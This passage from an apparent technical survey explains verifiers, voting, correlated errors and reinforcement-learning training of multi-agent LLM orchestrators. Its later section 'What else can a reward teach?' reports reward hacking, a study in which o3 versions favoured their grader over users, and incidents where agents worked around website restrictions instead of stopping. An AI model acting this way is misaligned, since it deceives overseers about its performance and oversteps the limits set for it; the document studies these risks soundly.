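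That last figure understates how well repair works, because a run in which an agent caught and fixed its only serious error would usually have succeeded and so would not be in a sample of failures. The causes of the errors are more informative. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A repair has to change whatever produced the error, and Wang and colleagues conclude that judges reading evidence the agents had ignored would have addressed more of these errors than checkpoints would.

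The simplest repair is to discard a rejected output and try again until one passes. Retrying can improve reliability only up to a limit, because some wrong outputs pass too. Suppose 30% of attempts at a hard step are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, it accepts 30 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, so an accepted output is correct 68% of the time, however many retries the system allows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such a limit on two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests. No number of retries let a weak model match the first-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

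### Proofs, tests, rules and judges

Verifiers differ in what an accepted output is guaranteed to have:

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The output satisfies a formal statement in every case the statement covers | A statement that doesn't express what the user wanted |
| Executable test | The program behaves as expected on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs |
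| Rule | The output or action doesn't break that rule | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| Model as judge | Another model found the output acceptable | Errors that the judge overlooks or would make itself |

The order is only a rough guide, since a proof about the wrong claim is less useful than a good test. Tests can reject correct work as well as accept incorrect work, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found both mistakes in the tests it relied on. A model judge gives no guarantee, but it can assess qualities that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a letter to a customer explains a decision clearly.

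A program that can inspect the result directly usually checks it more accurately than a model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 tasks in which agents operated desktop software. A hard-coded verifier agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, and a model judge on 95. The verifier read the application's exact state, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots and the agent's log and so sometimes accepted results that were close but wrong.

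### Judges and stronger agents

A judge's error rate also depends on which agent's work it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) analysed 15 automatic evaluators of web agents, 14 of them based on language models, using runs labelled by human experts. Every evaluator was more likely to accept failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four agents, than failed runs by the others on the same tasks, by an average of 5 points. Every evaluator was less likely to accept failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, by an average of 6.7 points.

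Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but Li found the same pattern among 35 coding agents and among eight versions of a different coding agent. In the formula, c falls as r rises, so a builder who upgrades the agent but keeps the same judge can't assume that the judge will still catch the same share of errors.

Part of the trend may come from the labels. For the coding agents, "failed" meant failing the project's tests, but good patches sometimes fail those tests. If stronger agents write more good patches that fail, some of the judges' apparent mistakes were correct judgments. Human labels are imperfect too, since two experts agreed on only 89% of the web runs they both labelled.

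A judge can also notice a problem without triggering any action. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations.

In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring form had no category for these, so the judge marked nearly all of them down under "brand voice". These scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded assertion. Detection without enforcement had failed in the same way against the claims that Xie and colleagues planted.

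### A million steps without an error

Voting needs no verifier, only several attempts at the same step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it in a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER has three parts:

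1. **One agent per move.** Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive the rest of the history, so its context stays short.
2. **Voting.** Several agents attempt the same move, and MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. **Discarding.** MAKER throws away any response that is malformed or too long, and asks again instead of trying to rescue an answer from it.

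Suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win instead, and the reversed sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

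1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead, k, by one adds about one vote per step and makes a wrong decision 99 times less likely. The lead therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method can reach a million steps.

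Voting works only if the steps are small, because agents' votes agree only when their whole outputs match, and long outputs rarely do. If each agent made 1,000 moves at once, with 99% accuracy per move, it would produce either the correct sequence or the most likely wrong one only once in about 23,000 attempts.

### The run and its cost

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves, then chose OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of three votes. With that lead, a model that is 99% accurate would have only a 36% chance of completing the puzzle. A 95% chance requires an error rate below about 0.36%, and gpt-4.1-mini's rate was about 0.1% for responses of normal length. The system made every move correctly.

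The run used at least three responses per move, which took over 3.1 million model calls. Even the shortest first-round responses were 256 tokens long, so it produced roughly 800 million tokens or more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Of those, o3-mini made fewer errors but cost more per call. gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token but made so many errors that the extra votes would have made it more expensive overall. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but its hosting service was less dependable.

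### Three assumptions behind the result

**The steps are known in advance.** The prompt told every agent how to choose a move. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. MAKER therefore tested whether agents could carry out a plan, but not whether they could find one. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents vote on how to break up multiplication problems. With enough votes, that system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time, but multiplication also has well-known steps.

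**Voting assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step.** If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that in repeated sampling from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. In the Adelaide claim, a hundred intake agents could all vote for "storm" because the form had no option for a cut cable.

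Voting also requires a single right answer that the votes can agree on. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that two correct programs can look completely different, which splits the vote. On one set of short programming problems, voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2 points.

**Samples don't share errors.** Meyerson and colleagues had some evidence for this, since two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common. But if errors had been independent, at most one or two moves in the full run should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Many more did, especially when the software tried to repair malformed responses. Discarding those responses raised average accuracy slightly and, more importantly, reduced the number of shared errors.

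One move took 18 votes to decide. In the published examples of wrong votes for this move, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These votes all proposed the same illegal move, but they recorded the resulting position in two different ways and so counted as two separate answers. This split helped the right answer win.

### Why not just write a program?

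A few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but Meyerson and colleagues use millions of model calls because they want to measure whether a system of models can carry out a very long task without a single error. The puzzle suits this test because the right answer at each step is known and adding disks makes the task longer without making any step harder.

That defence of the experiment is fair, but the objection still limits how widely the method applies. The features that make the puzzle suitable for voting (fixed steps, one right answer and a clear rule) also make it suitable for ordinary code. Voting is more useful for steps that need a model to interpret language but still have a single short answer, such as reading the date of loss from a customer's email.

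Individual models have also improved at long tasks. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues in 2025, GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy would be about 99.99% per step. At that accuracy, requiring a two-vote lead at each step would give a 99% chance of getting a million steps right, whereas a model with 99% accuracy per step would need a four-vote lead for the same chance.

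Tasks without a supplied plan remain much harder. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents long command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77. The newer GPT-6 Astra led on software reconstruction tasks, and its successful runs took a median of 37 steps, compared with 67 for Sol. It also repeated earlier commands much less often. These gains come from choosing better steps, and voting on a fixed list of steps can't improve that choice.

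### When the voters make the same mistake

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that a majority vote of five agents reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11%. They state that this assumes independent errors, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models correlated errors by adding a hidden condition that makes all the voters less accurate at once. If every agent is misled by the same detail on 1% of tasks, and independent errors make up the rest of the 5%, five votes leave an error rate of about 1.1%. More votes cannot bring it below 1%.

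Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is now the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes, and even an infinitely large panel with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% or so expected from independent judges.

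Kohli chose questions that people often disagree on and counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was worth about the same number of votes when the task was instead to choose the better of two responses.

Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can even be a bad sign if agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

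Shared errors weaken a single checker in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 5% and the second 10%. With independent errors, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time, so the second model exposes 90% of the first one's mistakes. In tests of 15 open-weight models, the average correlation between the text answers of two models was 0.25. At that level, the second model exposes only 57%. In the 20-step chain, even if every repair works, this lowers the chance of success from 90% to 65%.

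Gorbett and colleagues also compared model pairs from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly. A more accurate checker can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a different company.

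### Can a group know more than its vote?

A vote can't return an answer that none of the voters gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, so no way of choosing among the models' answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and some of those might have faulty answer keys.

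Most votes fall well short of this ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Diversity does bring some benefit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. On the hardest benchmark, where the reduction was largest, they also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers.

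### Is it the repair or the check?

When a system with a verifier does better than a model alone, the improvement could come from rejecting bad outputs, from having several outputs to choose from, or from the agent learning from its mistakes. Voboril and Szeider (2026), in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, partly separated these effects. A constraint model is a formal description of an optimisation problem, such as loading packages onto trucks at the lowest cost. A program called a solver uses this description to search for a good solution. In the same amount of time, a solver can find much better solutions from one correct description of a problem than from another.

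The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites a description to help the solver. It tests each version on three small examples. For each example, it checks that the new solution is allowed under the original description and compares its quality with that of the original solution. If a version fails, the agent diagnoses the problem and tries again. Once it has five valid versions, it picks the one it considers best.

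Voboril and Szeider compared this with plain sampling, in which the same model wrote several versions independently and software used the same tests to select one. They counted how many of 150 new examples the selected versions improved, covering 15 kinds of problem:

| Method | Examples improved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without testing | 64 |
| Best of 5 independent attempts | 101 |
| Agent that diagnoses and repairs | 102.8 (average of ten runs) |
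| Best of 10 | 110 |
| Best of 20 | 106 |
| Best of 20, chosen with knowledge of the results | 128 |

The agent's ability to diagnose and repair gave it no clear advantage over five independent attempts. Its differences from the larger samples are also small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, testing several attempts and selecting one improved 37 more examples than a single untested attempt. Much of that gain may come simply from rejecting broken versions, since the single attempt was invalid for four of the 15 problems and none of their 40 examples counted as improved.

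The tests also caught errors in reasoning that sounded convincing. In one run, the agent removed a constraint because every optimal solution would satisfy it anyway, but the solver often stops at a time limit before finding one. The new version failed the test, and the agent later found a sound way to leave the constraint out.

Repair had little chance to help here, because the agent typically needed only six attempts to get five valid versions. Voboril and Szeider expect it to help more on problems where even 20 independent attempts might not produce a valid version. It should also help more when attempts change something outside the system, since an agent can't pay the same insurance claim five times and keep the best result.

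On these problems, however, better tests would probably have helped more than repair or more attempts. Going from 10 samples to 20 brought no improvement, even though the 20 samples contained versions good enough to improve 128 examples. The three small examples used for testing were too few to identify those versions.

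## How does an end-to-end system work without a fixed workflow?

After training on enough whole tasks, a model can choose its own steps on new ones. During training, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Voboril and Szeider's software also compared several attempts at a problem, but it kept the best one and left the model unchanged.

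### Learning from scored attempts

Supervised fine-tuning, an older method, trains a model to imitate complete examples. Sang and colleagues point out that people can easily label a photograph, but recording every search, reading and revision behind a research report is usually too expensive. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result.

A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The advantage of an attempt is

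(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model handles the Adelaide claim four times in a simulation, and the grader gives 1 for the right decision and 0 for anything else. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the outage, finds the cut cable and decides correctly | 1 | +1 |
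| 2 | Assumes a storm caused the outage and decides wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Looks up the outage, then asks for photographs until it runs out of steps | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Guesses, and happens to decide correctly | 1 | +1 |

Training makes the actions in attempts 1 and 4 more likely and those in attempts 2 and 3 less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change their probabilities. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each failure's −0.58, so a rare success has more influence. If all four scores had been equal, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

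The table also shows how crude the method is. It gives the lucky guess as much credit as the investigation, and it makes the sensible lookup in attempt 3 less likely. Over thousands of claims, most of this should average out, because looking things up leads to correct decisions more often than guessing does. But if the grader scores only the decision, averaging won't correct an agent's habit of skipping the identity check, because skipping it doesn't lower the score.

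### From research pipelines to research models

Sang and colleagues trace how three abilities moved from outside code into the model:

| Ability | Supplied from outside | Learned by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A separate planning program, or a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to plan through reinforcement learning |
| Tool use | Software that runs a single requested call, or a prompt that sets up a loop of thought, action and observation | OpenAI's o3 learned when to call which tool as part of its reasoning |
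| Memory | Software that summarises old messages and retrieves stored ones | Some models handle much longer contexts, and in a system called MemAct the model decides what to keep |

Research agents went through the same change. Perplexity's early search tool ran a fixed series of steps once. Google's first Deep Research agent searched over several rounds, but a hand-built pipeline still managed the rounds and the final report. OpenAI then trained its own o3-based Deep Research agent to work out the whole research process itself. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab followed with open models, including WebSailor and Tongyi DeepResearch.

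Suppose a user asks whether insurers cover spoiled food when a builder cuts the power. A one-pass pipeline retrieves pages and writes an answer from them, even if they are all about storms. A trained research agent can recognize that the pages don't answer the question and look for policy wordings on third-party damage. If two insurers define that damage differently, the agent can search again without a developer having anticipated that search.

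Scoring such work is difficult. Sang and colleagues warn that the open web is full of unreliable material, and that rewarding outcomes may encourage fabrication if a model reaches the expected answer through a coincidental association instead of evidence. Many research questions also have no answer key, so the reward has to depend on how insightful or critical a report is judged to be. If another model makes that judgment, its mistakes affect what the system learns.

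Memory still depends partly on outside software. Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a standard setup for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, that compresses the agent's history when it reaches 300,000 tokens. K3 also scored 90.4 without compression, keeping up to a million tokens in its context.

### Does general learning always win?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Sutton described similar histories in Go,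 speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that search and learning, unlike hand-built knowledge, keep improving as computing power gets cheaper.

A workflow partly reflects its builder's theory of how to do a task, so the argument applies to workflows. The insurance experiment by Dennis and colleagues only weakly supports the argument, because people wrote the procedure for both versions.

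Sutton's argument is about finding good solutions, but some parts of a constrained system serve a different purpose. The programs that learned chess by playing against themselves still got the rules from their programmers. An insurer's payment limit is a similar rule because it defines what the agent may do, regardless of what the agent would learn to do without it. General training also cannot supply facts about yesterday's events, such as who cut the cable in Adelaide, so the agent has to look them up or ask.

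Learning also needs many scored attempts. An insurer can simulate thousands of claims for spoiled food, but it can't easily do the same for a decision whose consequences take ten years to appear. Sutton's claim is also about the long run, so a builder who needs a working system this year may reasonably choose a hand-built structure now and throw it away later.

The argument also allows for some software outside the model. Sutton's winning methods include search as well as learning, and running many attempts and testing them is a form of search. MAKER used ordinary code to collect votes and became more accurate as it used more computing power.

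### How Kimi learns to delegate

Moonshot calls its method for training an orchestrator parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the orchestrator can use tools itself or create sub-agents and give them subtasks. Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and their reports count as observations, much like search results.

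Moonshot froze the sub-agents because the final score doesn't show which agents deserve credit for it. A sub-agent can do flawless work in a run that fails, or make a mistake in one that succeeds. Training all the agents together would also be less stable. Moonshot started with small sub-agents to save computing power and moved to larger ones later.

The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

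r_perf measures the quality of the final result. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it can settle into doing everything with a single agent and never discover when parallel work helps. But that reward creates a new temptation. The orchestrator can collect it by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task in any useful way, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". r_finish counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete.

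An orchestrator could still hand out trivial subtasks that are easy to complete. Moonshot therefore reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that in the end only the final result earns a reward. It also limits the orchestrator's critical steps, which approximate how long a run takes:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t))

The number of critical steps in each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 31 critical steps. Starting ten more sub-agents with trivial jobs has no benefit, because the total stays at 31. Dividing the original 52 steps of work more evenly among the three sub-agents, into 17, 17 and 18, cuts the total to 19.

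This measure removes the benefit of pointless sub-agents but doesn't penalize them. The ten extra agents would still use tokens, and according to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, swarm tasks consume significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

The training tasks include no instruction to work in parallel. Moonshot chose wide searches, long documents and large batches of downloads that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit. On wide searches, the trained swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and found the requested items more accurately. On BrowseComp, it reduced critical steps by only about 40%, probably because finding an obscure fact often requires following one clue to the next, which leaves less work to divide.

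According to the help page, the swarm now runs on Kimi K3 and still uses PARL. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with agent runs of up to a million tokens. The newest model, K3.1 Pro, dates from October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with far more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly across hundreds of domains. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

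In one of Moonshot's examples, K3.1 Pro chose its own steps to make a simulated human body walk. It ran experiments, diagnosed problems and revised the controller until the figure, which had been collapsing within seconds, walked for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the controller's reward failed to improve the arm movement, the model instead began testing how the simulated body responded to direct commands. A fixed workflow that only adjusted the reward and tried again would not have allowed that change of approach. However, Moonshot selected the example, so it doesn't show how often the model recovers when an approach fails.

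### Which decision earned the reward?

Even with the sub-agents frozen, it is unclear which of the orchestrator's decisions led to success. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) addresses this by replaying runs from the middle. Its orchestrator chooses an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks, and assigns each one to an agent. During training, the software goes back to one of these decisions, has the orchestrator decide again from the same history, and reruns the rest of the task. Because the history is identical, a difference in results is easier to attribute to that decision.

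It could still be down to luck, so the reward depends on how many continuations succeeded and how many there were. For k successes in n continuations, it is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one with no successes in n:

1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

B is the beta function, which appears in calculations about unknown probabilities. No successes give 0.5, one success in one continuation gives 0.83, and four in four give 0.996, so a single lucky run gets a lower value than consistent success.

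Of the two other rewards, one favours decisions that cost less than the alternatives, and the other favours plans that software can execute. A plan gets no reward for executability if it lacks a required field, names an agent that doesn't exist, or contains subtasks that wait for each other in a circle. A constrained system would run the same checks on every plan before using it. This system also uses them to train the orchestrator to write valid plans. On seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points.

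Researchers have given less attention to how a system decides when to stop, although failing to recognise when to stop was among the most common failures in MAST. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* divides orchestration into deciding when to create agents, which agents to choose, how they communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. As of May 2026, its survey of 84 works found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. In *E³-ORCH*, from September, the orchestrator decides when to finish but learns this only as a by-product of the other rewards.

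### How well do models orchestrate?

*SwarmBench*, published in August 2026, tests orchestration separately from other skills. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer the task itself, and it sees only part of the task's material. It has to create sub-agents, choose a model for each from a common pool, and combine their reports. The benchmark has 400 examples of eight kinds of task. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the ten orchestrators.

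| Orchestrator | Downloading batches of files | Finding the cause of a system failure | Wide web search | Average of all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 32.8 |

Even the best model did poorly when sub-agents had to work out the cause of a failure from different kinds of evidence. A model judge rating the orchestrators' work gave its lowest scores for combining results, especially for the weaker models. This fits the earlier point about omissions in sub-agents' reports.

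Kimi K2.5's result is the most surprising, because Moonshot had trained it on wide searches and large downloads. It also ran the most sub-agents at once, yet Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. One possible explanation is that K2.5 learned to delegate partly through habits that suit Moonshot's harness and sub-agents. *SwarmBench* used a different harness and other sub-agents, and took away the orchestrator's tools. The result is a reason to doubt that trained orchestration carries over unchanged to a new setting, though it doesn't show that PARL failed.

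All four models in the table have newer successors. Orchestration can improve without more training. In the same study, adding lessons extracted from earlier runs to the orchestrator's context, including advice on which model to choose for a job, improved performance on several of the tasks.

### When does it help to train several roles?

PARL trains one role and freezes the others. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains every role in three small workflows. In one, an evaluator checks a generator's answer and can send it back. In another, three voters answer and an aggregator produces the final answer. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer combines their work. Every role receives the same reward, based only on the final answer.

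These are the results on mathematics problems for Qwen3-1.7B, the middle of three model sizes, when each type of role had its own trainable parameters:

| System | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one response | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Voters and aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1% | 55.5% |

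All three workflows improved a great deal, but so did the single model. For a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues put the model they had trained alone into every role of each workflow. It matched or beat the jointly trained roles in the voting and orchestrator workflows. Only the generator and evaluator workflow gained from joint training, on mathematics at all three model sizes and on coding at the two smaller ones.

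Their advantage came from finishing incomplete responses. The mathematics responses had a limit of 5,120 tokens, and many attempts ran out of space. The evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. This was a real joint strategy, but simpler changes could replace much of it at the two larger sizes. A fixed rule that retried every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single model write a longer response closed most of the gap.

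Sharing one set of parameters among all roles usually worked less well than using separate parameters. The short outputs of the roles that made the final decision had too much influence on training, which slowed learning in the roles that solved the problems. But with separate parameters, accuracy in several runs fell after reaching its peak.

The models were small, each configuration was trained only once, and none of the tasks involved tools or long runs, so the results may not apply to a system like Kimi's swarm. They do suggest that a sensible first step is to train one model and try it in every role before training a team. Joint training seems most promising when roles respond to each other over several turns.

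### What else can a reward teach?

Spurious parallelism is a minor example of how training favours whatever raises the score, even when that isn't what the builder wants. If the grader rewards a claims agent for closing cases and satisfying customers, the agent may score as well by approving doubtful claims as by investigating them.

A model might go further and learn to work out what its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

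This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model in that direction, because the versions came from the same run. The evidence doesn't show how often released models behave this way, since they also get safety training and rarely face such a clear conflict. The risk for a builder is that an agent could do well on every test that resembles its grader and less well where nobody is scoring it.

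Outcome rewards can also discourage an agent from stopping. Suppose a website refuses a request in a training task. The agent stops and reports the refusal in two attempts, scoring 0, and works around it to complete the task in two others, scoring 1. By the formula above, the workaround gets an advantage of +1 and stopping gets −1. Unless the grader scores stopping as correct, training makes the agent more persistent when it should stop.

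Moonshot AI acknowledges a mild form of this, which it calls "excessive proactiveness", in K3. It says K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request, because training emphasised long and difficult tasks. It recommends writing more explicit limits into the model's instructions.

Anthropic reported more serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During evaluations and the company's own use, Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

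The incidents show that capable agents sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to work around. They don't establish that outcome rewards caused this behavior, and the share of cases that involved a workaround doesn't measure how often such cases occur across all of Claude's runs. Low impact is only partly reassuring, because impact depends on what the agent could access as well as what it tried to do.

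### The harness that remains

Moonshot's remedy was an instruction, while Anthropic's was a change to the harness. Even the most autonomous systems have a harness. In Kimi's swarm, the model decides how to divide the work, but ordinary software starts the sub-agents, runs their tools and returns their reports. *E³-ORCH* fixes more in advance. Its orchestrator always cycles through choosing a goal, planning and acting, but it decides what each step contains.

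Training can make a model more dependent on its harness. K3 learned to act with its earlier reasoning in context, and Moonshot AI warns that its output may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't return all of that reasoning or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. Moonshot recommends a harness with verified compatibility and states which one it used for many of its benchmark results.

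An end-to-end system therefore differs from a constrained system in degree, and the difference can vary from one decision to another. An insurer could let a trained agent investigate the power cut in Adelaide in any order, with read-only access to the outage records, while code blocks any payment until an employee approves it.

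## Which design solves more tasks on the same budget?

Few experiments compare a whole constrained system with a whole end-to-end system. Most compare a team of agents with a single agent, which is a different question, since either design can use one agent or many. Three comparisons are easy to confuse:

| Comparison | What changes | In the Adelaide claim |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents or one | How many agents share the work | Separate agents check coverage, weather and fraud, or one agent does all three |
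| Fixed or free steps | Who chooses the next step | Code always runs the coverage check first, or the model decides |
| Checked or unchecked output | Whether anything can reject a result | A program compares the payout with the policy limit, or the payout goes straight through |

Most studies change only the number of agents, and many of them give the team a much larger budget.

### What a conversation costs

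Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls. If the single agent makes only one, the team's advantage may come from the nine extra calls and not from the discussion.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a majority vote among five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a five-agent debate and 67.0% for a single answer. The vote used the answers the debaters gave before they saw each other's, so it took less computation than the debate.

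Even five samples against five agents is not an equal budget, because debaters also read each other's messages. The number of independent samples that use as many tokens as one debate is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. KT counts the calls. The other term counts the messages the agents read, because each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages in every round after the first. If r is one half, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent samples.

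A comparison can be conclusive even when the budgets differ. If a single agent uses no more than the team and does at least as well, the team's coordination has brought no gain. A comparison can show that the team is better only if the single agent has at least as large a budget. PACE applies this rule separately to each resource, such as tokens, money or time.

### Nine studies, re-examined

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. For 318 comparisons, the studies reported results for both a single answer and a group of independent samples. The multi-agent team beat the single answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did no better than the independent samples. Most of those 53 wins over the single answer were small enough to be noise.

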